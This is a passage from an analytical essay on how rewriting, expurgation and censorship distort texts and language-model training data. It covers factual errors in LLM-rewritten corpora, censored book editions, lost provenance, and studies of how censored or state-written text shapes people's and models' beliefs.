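The printed extract ends with a note that the conversation continues, so the parent may mention Duluth or the three men later. A single page also can't show how often such errors occur. But the researchers chose it to illustrate the method's success, so it is unlikely to be among the worst rewrites. Elsewhere, Maini and colleagues describe the rewriting as "preserving key factual content", with the Holocaust as their example. That description is true in the broadest sense if a model learns from these rewrites that lynchings happened and were wrong, but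 their own sample contradicts it by any stricter standard.

### How often rewriting models get facts wrong

The most useful count comes from medicine. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French health technology company Doctolib rewrote medical web pages to train an encoder. An encoder is a type of model that analyzes text without writing any, for example to find drug names in a doctor's notes. Doctolib wanted to fit more medical terms into each page and present them in more varied styles, so the rewriting had nothing to do with values.

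The researchers took several precautions against errors. They told the rewriting model to invent no medical facts, values or entities. Before the rewriting, they discarded pages with too little medical content, partly to keep the model from making things up. They also compared 19 rewriting setups beforehand, with another model grading the results from 0 to 5 for faithfulness. The model they chose scored 4.52, and the scores ranged from 1.94 to 4.54.

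Then they took 501 finished rewrites and had a language model compare each with its source.

| Type of error | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Invented facts: a specific claim about the case that the source does not support | 9.0% |
| Changed clinical relations, such as which drug treats which condition | 3.6% |
| Altered negation, such as a lost "not" | 1.6% |
| At least one of these | 10.4% |

With a sample of this size, the last figure could be anywhere between about 8% and 13%. It also may not match the rate in the whole corpus, because the researchers sampled equally from ordinary web pages, PDF files and Wikipedia, while ordinary web pages make up about nine-tenths of the medical documents they collected. They reread every rewrite that the judging model had flagged for invented facts and found that most of the flags were correct. Some of the incorrect flags were for rewrites that only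 explained a concept already in the source. The researchers don't report rereading the rewrites that passed, so the count leaves out any errors the judge missed.

The model repeatedly failed in two ways. When a source was thin or garbled but had passed the earlier check, the model sometimes invented a smooth clinical story to go with it. The Duluth caption, only a few lines long, was also a thin source. The second failure was turning cautious statements into firm ones, and in one case the model reversed the meaning of a guideline on prescribing. Huang and colleagues don't report how often this second failure occurred. Claude Haiku did something similar when it deleted a student's "perhaps" while correcting grammar, so the problem is not limited to one model or to medicine.

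A lost hedge is easy to overlook because every noun and number stays the same. But if a rewrite changes "the drug may help some patients" to "the drug helps patients," a model trained on it learns something nobody has established. Safety rewriting could make claims either too tentative or too firm. The Duluth parent is oddly tentative about racism, while a warning for children about drugs or diets might well be firmer than the evidence supports.

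Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of text rewritten for values. There are reasons to expect more errors in such text. The classroom prompts ask a model to invent new speakers and scenes, and they allow it to drop harmful ideas. The model that wrote SafeWeb is also older and much smaller than the one Doctolib used. But a page that the filter caught for a swear word may contain few facts to get wrong, whereas a medical page is full of doses and diagnoses. The French figure shows that careful instructions don't stop a model from inventing things, but it can't serve as an estimate for SafeWeb.

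In another study, *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained a small model to rewrite web pages and rewarded it for staying close to the source. For 30,000 sampled pages, they checked how many of each page's key points its rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than rewrites from two earlier methods that rely on instructions alone. One is the Wikipedia-style paraphrasing that Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced in 2024.

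By those figures, RePro omitted at most 5% of the key points. If that is 92% fewer than the worst earlier method omitted, that method omitted at most about 62%. The true figure could be much lower, but a 92% reduction would still imply that simple instructions lost far more key points than training did.

RePro learns by trial and reward, like the detoxification model that Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained. Each version *x′* of an original *x* earns a reward:

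*r* = 3 × [*Q*(*x′*) − *Q*(*x*)] + *S* + *F* + *L*

*Q* is a quality grade from another model. The other three terms are each 1 if the version passes a check and 0 if it fails. *S* checks that the meaning is similar enough by an automatic measure, *F* checks that the format is the same, and *L* checks that the new version is at most 1.25 times as long as the old one. Without the length check, the rewriting model wrote much longer texts that could include irrelevant information. When it was given instructions but no training, it tended to write short summaries.

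RePro's reward for similarity would not have detected the change in the textbook caption. It scores the page as a whole, so changing "slaves" to "workers" in one sentence of a long page, or adding "these" before "Germans", would hardly affect the score. RePro is good at keeping a model close to its source, but it can miss a one-word change that makes an otherwise faithful page false.

The French audit and the count of key points also detect different errors. Counting key points shows which claims in the original survived, so it would catch the missing year and city in the Duluth rewrite but not the trees, since the caption doesn't mention what the men hung from. The French audit checks the rewrite for unsupported claims, so it would catch the trees but miss the missing year. A developer checking whether rewritten text is faithful would need both methods, plus a way to detect lost hedges.

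Keeping rewrites faithful to their sources need not make the resulting model worse. Yu and Xiong trained models on equal parts original and rewritten text and tested them on 22 tasks, scored from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. The average was 21.7 when they rewarded both quality and the three checks. When they rewarded quality alone, it was 19.5, little better than the 18.9 for a model trained on the same amount of original text. Describing the rewards in the prompt, without any training, barely helped. These models had only 400 million parameters, but the result weakens the argument that good training text has to depart from its sources.

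### What the trivia scores can show

If rewriting removes or distorts facts, a model trained on rewritten text should know less. Results from the safety pretraining project give one hint that it does. The project's nine tests of general ability include TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions. The table compares TriviaQA scores with the average and with scores on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to.

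| Pretraining text | TriviaQA | Winogrande | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the raw text | 35.2% | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 34.6% | 58.6% | 42.7% |
| Rewrites added | 33.0% | 61.2% | 43.5% |
| Refusals and moral lessons added as well | 33.3% | 60.6% | 42.9% |

The trivia score was 2.2 points lower with the rewritten text than with the raw text, while the average score was slightly higher. We would expect this if rewriting made the model lose facts but did no other harm. In Maini and colleagues' table, the model trained only on the safe pages answered more trivia questions correctly than the one trained with rewrites, although they argue that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual coverage.

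Still, 2.2 points is weak evidence, because each score apparently comes from a single training run and is reported without a margin of error. Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, rose by 3.7 points between the same two rows, though nobody has suggested that classroom scripts teach that skill. Winogrande is a much smaller test, so its scores vary more by chance, but a change that large is a reason not to look for an explanation for every difference in the table.

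In the follow-up study by Sam and colleagues, the model trained on rewrites from the start did better on trivia than the model trained on safe pages, so rewriting does not reliably reduce a model's knowledge of trivia.

Yu and Xiong provide another comparison, in which models of three sizes were tested on world knowledge and again scored from 0 to 100. In the ReWire method, a model with 70 billion parameters reasons about a page before rewriting it.

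| Pretraining text | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 20.1 | 28.7 | 36.5 |
| With Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 20.1 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| With ReWire's rewrites | 21.2 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| With RePro's rewrites (1-billion-parameter version) | 22.1 | 29.8 | 37.2 |

Plain paraphrasing slightly lowered world knowledge in the two larger models, which fits the idea that omissions add up. But ReWire raised it at every size and did best in the larger models, although its rewrites also omitted more key points than RePro's. This may be partly because ReWire's sample came from a larger pool of pages. Its large rewriting model may also have added facts from its own training. Yu and Xiong suggest that explanation for a different method, in which a model writes questions and answers about a page.

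Knowledge tests are therefore a poor substitute for checking the text. If a rewriting model adds true facts from memory, the rewrite is less faithful to the original, but a new model trained on it may score higher on quizzes. Conversely, SafeWeb's long conversations contain few facts per token, so using them for part of a fixed amount of training could lower a model's trivia scores even if every sentence in them were true.

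Quiz questions also mostly cover well-known facts, which appear in many documents. Rewriting is more likely to destroy facts found on only a few pages, such as what a mob in Duluth used as a gallows. A better test would draw its questions from the original text of the flagged pages. Researchers could put the same questions to a model trained on the originals and a model trained on the rewrites, and count wrong answers separately from answers of "I don't know". They would also need to train each model several times, because they must first know how much the scores vary when the text stays the same.

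## How authors, dates and versions disappear

To check an altered text against its source, a reader has to know that somebody altered it and have a copy of the source. Readers of books have often lacked both, usually because publishers routinely reprinted altered texts, not because anyone planned to deceive them.

### The school edition of *Fahrenheit 451*

Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, first published in 1953, is a novel about a future America in which firemen burn books. In January 1967 its publisher, Ballantine Books, issued a paperback for high schools under a new imprint, Bal-Hi. Ballantine told Bradbury about the imprint but did not involve him in the changes to his text.

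In *Fahrenheit 451*, a bibliography of the novel's printings, Barrett (2011) puts the number of changed words or phrases at about 100, in a book of 50,000 words. Most were mild oaths such as "damn" and "for God's sake". The editors were inconsistent, deleting "drunk" on one page and keeping it on the next. They also changed "navels" to "ears" in the fire chief's remark about people "with their navels to be kept clean", which Barrett thinks leaves the remark almost meaningless. Barrett also argues that removing the oaths makes the growing anger of the hero, Montag, less apparent.

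In a 1979 afterword, Bradbury gave a lower count, "some 75 separate sections". Both figures can be right if some sections contained more than one change. He also believed that the editors had altered the text gradually over the years, but Barrett traces the changes to the first school printing.

The school edition differed from the ordinary one in having the Bal-Hi name on the cover and a note to teachers and parents inside, although its back cover carried the line "This is an original publication—not a reprint". Ballantine kept selling the unaltered paperback for ten cents more. In 1976, apparently by accident, it used the school text for a book club edition in March and for its regular paperback in April. These copies had neither the Bal-Hi name nor the note, so nothing in them showed that the text was the school version rather than Bradbury's.

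The usual account gives the wrong date for when Ballantine began printing only the altered text. Reason's *Fahrenheit 451 Was Once Sanitized for Public Schools* (2022) reports that this lasted from 1973 until Bradbury complained in 1979. Barrett's bibliography lists regular paperbacks with the full text from 1974 and 1975, and the altered text replaced it only in 1976. The earlier date may come from the school edition, which Ballantine last printed in October 1973. Barrett could not examine every printing, but the bibliography is much better evidence than the repeated story. By its dates, Ballantine printed only the altered text for about three and a half years, rather than about six.

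Students and teachers at two high schools noticed that their classroom copies differed from earlier printings and wrote to Bradbury. Ballantine then reset the whole book, and the full text returned in October 1979. The discovery depended on still having earlier printings to compare.

The dates printed in the books would not have helped much. Different later copies list Ballantine's 23rd printing as February 1970, February 1971 or July 1971.

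A program preparing a corpus could easily keep the expurgated version and drop the original by mistake, as Ballantine did. The two versions differ in about one word in 500, so software that removes near-duplicates would probably treat them as the same book and keep one, regardless of which one Bradbury wrote.

### Franco's censors in new editions

Spain's censorship laws lapsed with the constitution of 1978, but the books that the censors had cut stayed on the shelves, and publishers kept reprinting them. Cornellà-Detrell (2021) reports in *La censura franquista y el patrimonio bibliográfico* that many of these publishers had opposed Franco and suffered under his censors, and that they often didn't know the text they owned was incomplete.

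Ira Levin's *Rosemary's Baby* is a horror novel about a pregnant woman whose neighbors turn out to worship the devil. The 1969 Spanish translation gives away this secret in its title, *La semilla del diablo* ("the devil's seed"). It also omits two long passages that the censors thought glorified Satan, according to Cornellà-Detrell in The Conversation. The cuts remove some of what the characters admire in the devil, so a Spanish critic could reasonably blame Levin for making his villains' faith unconvincing. Publishers reissued this version about 20 times between 1980 and 2018, and it is also sold as an e-book.

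The censor's cuts to James Baldwin's *Go Tell It on the Mountain* include references to birth control and details of the main characters' sex lives. A Spanish book club reissued the censored text in 2001 as part of humanity's literary heritage, in a series sponsored by UNESCO. Readers who wanted to know what Baldwin wrote about sex and religion in 1953 got an incomplete version under his name.

A cut translation can outlast a complete one. Censors trimmed Ian Fleming's *Thunderball* in 1966 and 1974. A full translation appeared in 1999, but publishers reissued the cut version in 2003 and 2011. By 2021 the full translation was out of print, and the cut one was the only version on sale, in print and as an e-book.

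Cornellà-Detrell also counted copies in the shared catalogue of Spain's state public libraries.

| Novel | Complete text published in Spain | Censored copies | Complete copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Faulkner, *Soldiers' Pay* | 2010 | 355 | 22 |
| Dolores Medio, *Nosotros, los Rivero* | 2018 | 678 | 60 |
| George Orwell, *Burmese Days* | 2003 | 117 | 224 |
| Alfonso Grosso, *La zanja* | 1982 | 380 | 654 |
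| Ian Fleming, *Thunderball* | 1999 | 13 | 188 |

The differences have little to do with anyone comparing texts. Many libraries hold Grosso's full text because it appeared in a prestigious series that they buy automatically. They hold few censored copies of *Thunderball* because libraries restricted popular fiction under Franco. A censor proposed 62 cuts to the 1957 translation of Faulkner's novel, but the new translation of 2010 does not mention them. Several libraries that held only the old version recommended the novel for the centenary of the First World War. Orwell's novel is even harder to sort out because the censored translation is called *La marca* and the complete one *Los días de Birmania*, so a reader might not realize that they are the same book.

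Restoring a text can also blur its date. Ana María Matute wrote *Luciérnagas* in the 1940s, and censorship forced her to rework it before it could appear in 1955 under another title. When she recovered the original in 1993, she revised its style throughout, so part of the uncensored novel dates from decades after the first draft. Luis Goytisolo, by contrast, left more than 60 cuts in place when he reissued his *Antagonía* novels in 2012, because he thought they did not change the meaning. These books have several legitimate versions, and readers need to know which one they are reading.

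### The editor of *The Family Shakespeare*

The Bowdlers' 1807 edition appeared without an editor's name. According to UNC Libraries, historians traditionally credited Thomas Bowdler, until Noel Perrin argued convincingly in *Dr. Bowdler's Legacy* that Thomas's sister Henrietta had done the work. An article in Smithsonian Magazine is more cautious about how much each of them contributed. It repeats the suggestion that Henrietta's role may have been hidden because a respectable woman could not admit to cutting indecent passages without also admitting that she understood them.

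Library catalogues still disagree about whether Thomas or Henrietta Bowdler edited *The Family Shakespeare*. Senate House Library's entry names Thomas as the editor in its heading but credits Henrietta in the description underneath. Golda Meir Library credits Thomas with both the cuts and the preface. Both libraries quote the preface's aim of removing "every thing that could give just offence to the religious and virtuous mind", but Senate House attributes these words to Henrietta and Golda Meir attributes them to Thomas. The difference matters to anyone studying what women of the time could publish.

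Because the book had no name on it, people credited it to Thomas, the more famous Bowdler, and writers repeated this for two centuries. A language model would probably also credit Thomas if most of the documents in its corpus did, even if the corpus included the more recent scholarship that corrects the attribution.

### E-books that changed after purchase

When Puffin revised Roald Dahl's children's books in 2023, some e-books that people already owned changed too, unlike their printed copies. Fox News quotes a report in The Times that e-book copies of *Matilda* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* bought before the revision changed automatically. The Deccan Herald describes a British reader, Clarissa Aykroyd, who saw a reference to Joseph Conrad disappear from *Matilda* on her Kindle. Owners of R. L. Stine's *Goosebumps* e-books lost, among other things, a description of a character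 with "at least six chins".

American editions of Dahl were unaffected, so readers in London and New York could open e-books with the same title and author and find different texts. Automatic updates can correct misprints, and an author may want readers to have the latest version, but overwriting the old file also removes the easiest way to discover what changed. The students who wrote to Bradbury had older paperbacks to consult, while an e-book owner who remembers Conrad in *Matilda* needs a printed copy or somebody else's file to prove that he was mentioned.

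### One page in a rewriting pipeline

Training text can lose its history in several steps. Suppose, for example, that a local history website reprints a March 1912 newspaper column from an Ohio town. In the column, the mayor uses a slur for Italians and writes that they brought typhoid to the town's wells. The website puts his name, the newspaper's name and the date above the column, and adds a note below it that an engineer later traced the outbreak to a leaking sewer.

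First, a program extracts the main text and discards menus, captions and other clutter. It may also discard the heading and the note if the page's code places them outside the main text. Next, the program may divide a long text into pieces. With the 300-token limit of the 2024 paraphrasing recipe, the accusation and the engineer's finding could easily end up in different pieces.

The rewriting model then works on whatever it receives. With a prompt for encyclopedic prose, it might write, "Italian immigrants brought typhoid to the town's wells." With a prompt for schoolchildren, it might write that long ago some people unfairly blamed newcomers for an illness. The encyclopedic sentence is politely worded but false, and the children's sentence is true but too vague to check. Either version could have lost all of the following:

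| Detail of the original | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Author | A man with power over the town made the accusation |
| Date | He made it during the outbreak, before the engineer's finding |
| Publisher | An editor was willing to print it in the town's newspaper |
| Quotation marks | The words are the mayor's, not the website's |
| Who is asserting the claim | The website reports the accusation without endorsing it |
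| Version | The words are from 1912, not from a later summary |

The loss of the speaker can turn a true statement into a false one. If *p* is the claim that Italians brought the typhoid, the website states:

The mayor asserted *p* in March 1912.

That sentence is true even though *p* is false. The encyclopedic rewrite drops the first three words and the date, and so asserts *p*. The rewriting model can make this mistake without inventing anything, so a check that looks only for new names or numbers would not catch it.

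### Why a slur needs a name and a date

With the mayor's name and the date, the slur shows that an elected official in 1912 could use the word in print and expect to stay respectable. With enough dated examples, a historian can work out when newspapers stopped printing the word and who kept using it. The false claim likewise shows whom a town's leaders blamed when people fell ill.

Without a name and a date, the sentence could come from a novel, a recent forum post or a critic's parody. It no longer shows anything about 1912, but it can still insult Italians and misinform people about typhoid. A language model can learn to associate such language with that period if the column follows a heading with the year 1912, but without the heading it can learn only that people write such things. Similarly, an article from a state news agency reads like independent reporting once the agency's name is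 gone.

Keeping the name while changing the words creates a different problem. A rewrite in which the mayor politely regrets "health challenges among new residents" in 1912 is false evidence of how officials spoke at the time. Barrett retells how the eminent critic F. R. Leavis mistakenly found early signs of Henry James's mature style in James's first published novel, *Roderick Hudson*. Leavis was quoting a version that James had thoroughly rewritten some thirty years later, when his style was already mature.

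Many web pages lose little when their authors and dates disappear. An explanation of how to solve a quadratic equation is equally correct whoever wrote it, and plenty of pages never had a reliable date. The damage is mostly to history, politics, journalism and personal testimony, where who is speaking is part of the information. Safety filters are especially likely to send these pages for rewriting because they quote real people's insults and accusations.

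### Whether source tracing survives rewriting

Researchers have tried to give models something like footnotes. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which every document in the corpus gets a unique identifier. After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on questions whose answers come with the identifier of a supporting document. For a prompt *z*, the model should then produce a pair:

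*z* → ⟨*r*, *c*⟩

Here *r* is the response and *c* identifies the document that supports it. The test uses documents that were in the pretraining corpus but not in the fine-tuning examples, so a model cannot pass by memorizing the citations in those examples.

Whether this survives rewriting depends on when the developer assigns the identifiers. If that happens after rewriting, *c* leads to the rewritten page, where the user finds the claim about typhoid with no mention of the mayor. If each rewrite inherits its original's identifier, *c* leads back to the 1912 column, and the user can discover the error. This is better, but the citation may look wrong because the original doesn't support what the model learned. Even a correct identifier only identifies a document, rather than the speaker quoted in it, so the model could cite the history website correctly and still repeat the mayor's accusation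 as the website's own view.

Another approach is to search the corpus after the model has answered. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training text, then ranks the documents that contain them. An index of the corpus makes the search fast, and users can easily verify an exact match.

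Exact matching works badly once the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which for *n* searches is:

MRR = (1/*n*) Σ 1/rank<sub>i</sub>

The rank is the true source's position in the list of results, so a method that always puts the source first scores 1, or 100%. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points below a method called HST. Each renamed identifier interrupts a match, so a long snippet breaks into short fragments that many unrelated programs share.

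If a rewrite changes each token independently with probability *q*, the chance that a stretch of *w* tokens stays unchanged is (1 − *q*)<sup>*w*</sup>. When one token in ten changes, about 48% of seven-token stretches stay unchanged, but only 21% of 15-token stretches and 0.5% of 50-token stretches do. These figures are rough because real edits come in clusters. But a model that turns a newspaper column into a children's conversation changes far more than one token in ten.

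The code experiment concerns changes between the training text and the text being traced. Rewriting the corpus itself causes a further problem that better matching would not solve. If a model repeats a sentence from a rewritten page word for word, OLMoTrace can easily find that page. The match is correct, because the model did train on the page, but the page is another model's paraphrase and may have no author, date or link to the original.

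Dataset documentation can supply the missing authors, dates and versions, because a developer can keep it outside the text that the model rewrites. *Dolma* (2024) presents an open corpus of three trillion tokens that outsiders can examine. The paper's table of similar models includes StableLM 2, whose developers had not shared the composition of its training data. Openness did not obviously reduce quality, since a small model trained on Dolma did slightly better on average than TinyLlama, which had trained on roughly as many tokens.

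But people can read only the rewrites in an open corpus of rewritten pages, and a general description of the collection won't show them which sentences changed on each page. Maini and colleagues published their rewriting prompts, which is more than most developers do, but readers can't learn from a prompt that the Duluth caption lost its year. To trace such changes, they need a record for each rewrite with the address and date of the original, a stored copy of it, and the model and prompt that produced the new version. Barrett's bibliography does much the same for *Fahrenheit 451*, grouping the printings by typesetting and noting which ones have the altered text.

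Developers would find it much easier to keep such records from the start than to reconstruct them. The Spanish state archive holds more than 400,000 censorship records, but its database does not show whether censors cut anything from a book. Somebody has to read the file and compare editions, so Cornellà-Detrell proposes checking only the books that publishers have reissued since 1978 and adding the results to library catalogues. A rewriting program has both the original and the new version in memory, so it could save the link between them automatically.

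Even complete records would be of use mainly to auditors if they were kept in a separate file, because the model would still train on the sentence about typhoid without its attribution. A user who asks about the outbreak may then get that sentence back with no sign that it began as a mayor's accusation.

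## What readers and models come to believe

Comparing two versions of a text shows what changed, but not whether the change affected anyone's opinions. People forget or distrust what they read, or know better from other sources, and models train on many other documents about the same subject. So researchers measure beliefs separately, by surveying people and testing models. A model's "belief" here means only a tendency to produce some statements more often than others.

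### New politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks in every province except Shanghai, a few provinces at a time. The government's planning documents stated that the reform should shape pupils' political views. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the staggered schedule to test whether it did.

The schedule made a good natural experiment because the switch was abrupt. The first pupils to get the new books studied them for three years and took a college entrance exam based on them, while pupils one year ahead had only the old books. Younger pupils might differ from older ones anyway, but provinces that kept the same books that year show how large the ordinary difference is. Suppose that trust in officials is 0.15 points higher in the younger class where the books changed, and 0.03 points higher where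 they did not. The estimated effect of the new books is then 0.12 points. The researchers made this comparison for all provinces and years at once:

*y*<sub>icp</sub> = *γ*<sub>c</sub> + *δ*<sub>p</sub> + *β* × *New*<sub>cp</sub> + *ε*<sub>icp</sub>

Here *y* is the answer of student *i*, who entered high school in year *c* in province *p*. The terms *γ* and *δ* account for what is typical of that year and that province. *New* is 1 for students who had the new books and 0 for the others, *β* is the effect of the new books, and *ε* covers everything else about the student.

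Nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, from 29 provinces, answered an online survey in spring 2013. The new books had moved their views of government, political institutions and markets in the intended direction by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 58th. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic but were warier of unrestrained democracy and free markets. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made them more trusting.

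Other parts of the reform failed. The researchers found no clear change in national identity or in attitudes toward ethnic minorities, and support for protecting the environment fell slightly. Students who had used the new books were less likely than other students to have invested in stocks or bonds, but were about as politically active.

Cantoni and colleagues doubt that the students had only learned which answers were safe, since many were openly critical. About 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower on a five-point scale. The effect was no different among students who disliked taking risks, who had the most reason to be careful. It also appeared among older students, so it had apparently lasted for some time after high school.

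The main weakness is the sample, because only 18.6% of the undergraduates replied and all of them attended one of China's most selective universities. The researchers then gave a paper survey to 347 students who had not completed the online one. Eight of the 12 summary measures showed effects in the same direction as before, but the results for views on ordinary people's judgment and for reported political activity were quite different. The government also did not choose at random the order in which provinces switched. Richer provinces tended to switch earlier, though adjusting for income changed the results little.

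The results apply only loosely to sanitized editions. The new textbooks added sections, dropped others and revised many more, and the entrance exam changed with them, so nobody can say how much any one kind of edit contributed. Students also studied these books for years because their university places depended on it. A novel read once in class would probably have less effect. Still, the students' opinions shifted even though they knew the government had written the curriculum and could find other views online.

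### Displays for Black History Month

In *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products*, Salter and Adams (2016) compared Black History Month displays from high schools in one Midwestern metropolitan area. Displays at mostly white schools tended to celebrate diversity and individual success, while those at schools with mostly Black or Latino students more often mentioned slavery, segregation and other barriers. One commercial poster showed Black inventors with the slogan "They didn't wait for opportunity. They invented it." The slogan leaves out why they had so little opportunity. Salter and Adams call this kind of history sanitized.

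They then ran two experiments on how such material affects people's views. In one, they randomly assigned 123 American undergraduates to three groups and asked them how far features of American society, such as the disproportionate number of Black and Latino people in the criminal justice system, were due to racism. Before answering, one group looked at photographs of displays from the mostly white schools and another looked at photographs from the other schools. The third group answered before seeing any photographs.

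In the other experiment, 37 white undergraduates read 12 facts about American history. One group's list barely mentioned Black Americans. The researchers replaced five of the facts for the other two groups. One of these groups read about achievements, such as Mae Jemison becoming the first African American woman in space, and the other read about barriers, such as the Supreme Court's ruling that Dred Scott, an enslaved man, was property and could not sue. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (not at all due to racism) to 7 (certainly due to racism).

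| Material about Black history | Display experiment | Fact experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 3.38 | 3.91 |
| Sanitized: diversity and achievements | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| Critical: more about racism and barriers | 4.13 | 4.74 |

In these experiments, sanitized material raised perceived racism less than critical material did, but did not lower it below the starting point. Students who saw sanitized displays perceived more racism than those who saw no displays, although that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). In the fact experiment, the corresponding difference was negligible.

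Even that needs some caution, because the main tests compared the critical group with the other two groups combined. They found differences of 0.46 standard deviations for the displays and 0.80 for the facts. The gap between the sanitized and critical displays alone was 0.29 points, which could easily arise by chance with about 41 people per group. The only hint that sanitized material was worse than no material came from questions about policies against racism. Students who had read about achievements supported such policies slightly less than the control group, at 3.21 against 3.54, but with only about a dozen people per group this means little.

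Whether a sanitized version does harm thus depends on what people would otherwise have seen. Alan Gribben defended his softened *Huckleberry Finn* by comparing it with no Twain at all, while his critics compared it with the original. These experiments give both sides some support, but the students answered right after seeing the material, so the effects may have faded within days. A higher score also isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no agreed figure for how much of a disparity is due to racism.

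Neither the textbook study nor these experiments compared readers of an expurgated novel or play with readers of the original. Comparing Gribben's edition with Twain's text shows that "a free slave" is misleading, but not how many readers it misleads. To find out, researchers could randomly assign school classes to read one or the other, then ask the pupils some weeks later whether free Black people lived in the United States before the Civil War and what Pap's tirade was about.

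### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Researchers began measuring how censored text affects language software before chatbots were common. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings made from two Chinese encyclopedias. Word embeddings are an older method that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Another group had made the embeddings for both encyclopedias with the same program.

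One was Baidu Baike, which reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. Its pages on sensitive subjects can cite only government media. The other was Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015. Baidu Baike is about 16 times as large, so it was an attractive source of training text.

To measure whether an encyclopedia presents a subject favorably, Yang and Roberts compared the word for it with lists of positive and negative words. The cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers is close to 1 when the words appear in similar company, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For a word *t*, the score is:

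*s*(*t*) = average cosine with the positive words − average cosine with the negative words

Suppose that in one embedding "democracy" has a cosine of 0.30 with "stability" and 0.10 with "chaos", so its score is the difference, 0.20. If the figures in the other embedding are 0.15 and 0.25, the score is −0.10, which means "democracy" is closer to "chaos" than to "stability" in the second encyclopedia. These numbers are invented, but the pair of words is the researchers' example.

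They did this for groups of related words, subtracted Wikipedia's average score from Baidu Baike's, and divided by the standard deviation. A negative result means Baidu Baike is less favorable. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. One pair of word lists matched themes of Chinese propaganda, such as stability and chaos, while the other contained general words of praise and blame.

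| Subject | Words such as "stability" and "chaos" | General praise and blame |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Dissidents and others it denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Democracy had more negative associations in Baidu Baike than in Chinese Wikipedia, and the Communist Party had much more positive ones. Dissidents had strongly negative associations with one pair of word lists but positive ones with the other. Yang and Roberts think the encyclopedia contained too little about these people to produce a clear association. They checked 18 names, and for two-thirds of them Chinese Wikipedia had more pages linking to the person, despite being much smaller. Baidu Baike had no page on the blind activist Chen Guangcheng. If censors delete every mention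 of a dissident, an embedding has hardly any sentences to learn from, so the result may reflect noise more than hostility.

Yang and Roberts also tested whether the difference affected a practical task. They trained three types of program to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labeled examples each time and changing only the embeddings. The best type was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia embeddings. For the other two types, the gap was about half a percentage point.

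The two versions of the program had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. In one headline, Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The version using Baidu Baike labeled it negative, while human readers and the Wikipedia version labeled it positive. Another headline asked whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture", and only the Wikipedia version disagreed with the human label. Errors like these offset each other in the overall score, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have found no reason to care which encyclopedia the program had learned from.

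A bias in a model's stored associations does not always show up in its output. Programs using Baidu Baike tended to label headlines about democracy more negatively, by 0.04 to 0.08 points depending on the type of program. But the Communist Party's large advantage in the embeddings shrank to between 0.01 and 0.03 points in the labels, and for two of the three types of program it could well have been chance.

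### State-written news in training text

Modern language models train on far more text than an encyclopedia holds, so a government's writing might make up too small a share to matter. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six connected studies of this question. Two of the researchers, Margaret Roberts and Eddie Yang, had also compared the encyclopedias.

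The group collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the official thought of Xi Jinping. It calls both collections state-coordinated media. The researchers then searched CulturaX, an open training collection with about 189 million Chinese documents, for text from these articles. They counted a document as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped substantially with those of a state-coordinated article.

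About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the term. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the matching documents. Pages often contained only a few copied passages among other material.

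The group notes that documents matching state text were about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only on its own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

Companies rarely disclose what their commercial models trained on, so the second study tested the models for memorized text. The researchers gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The models produced something close to the remaining words for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were probably in the training data, though the test can't show where they came from.

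### The pretraining experiment

Finding state-written text in a corpus does not show that it changes a model's answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled news media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
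- ordinary web documents of similar length, without the state-coordinated text.

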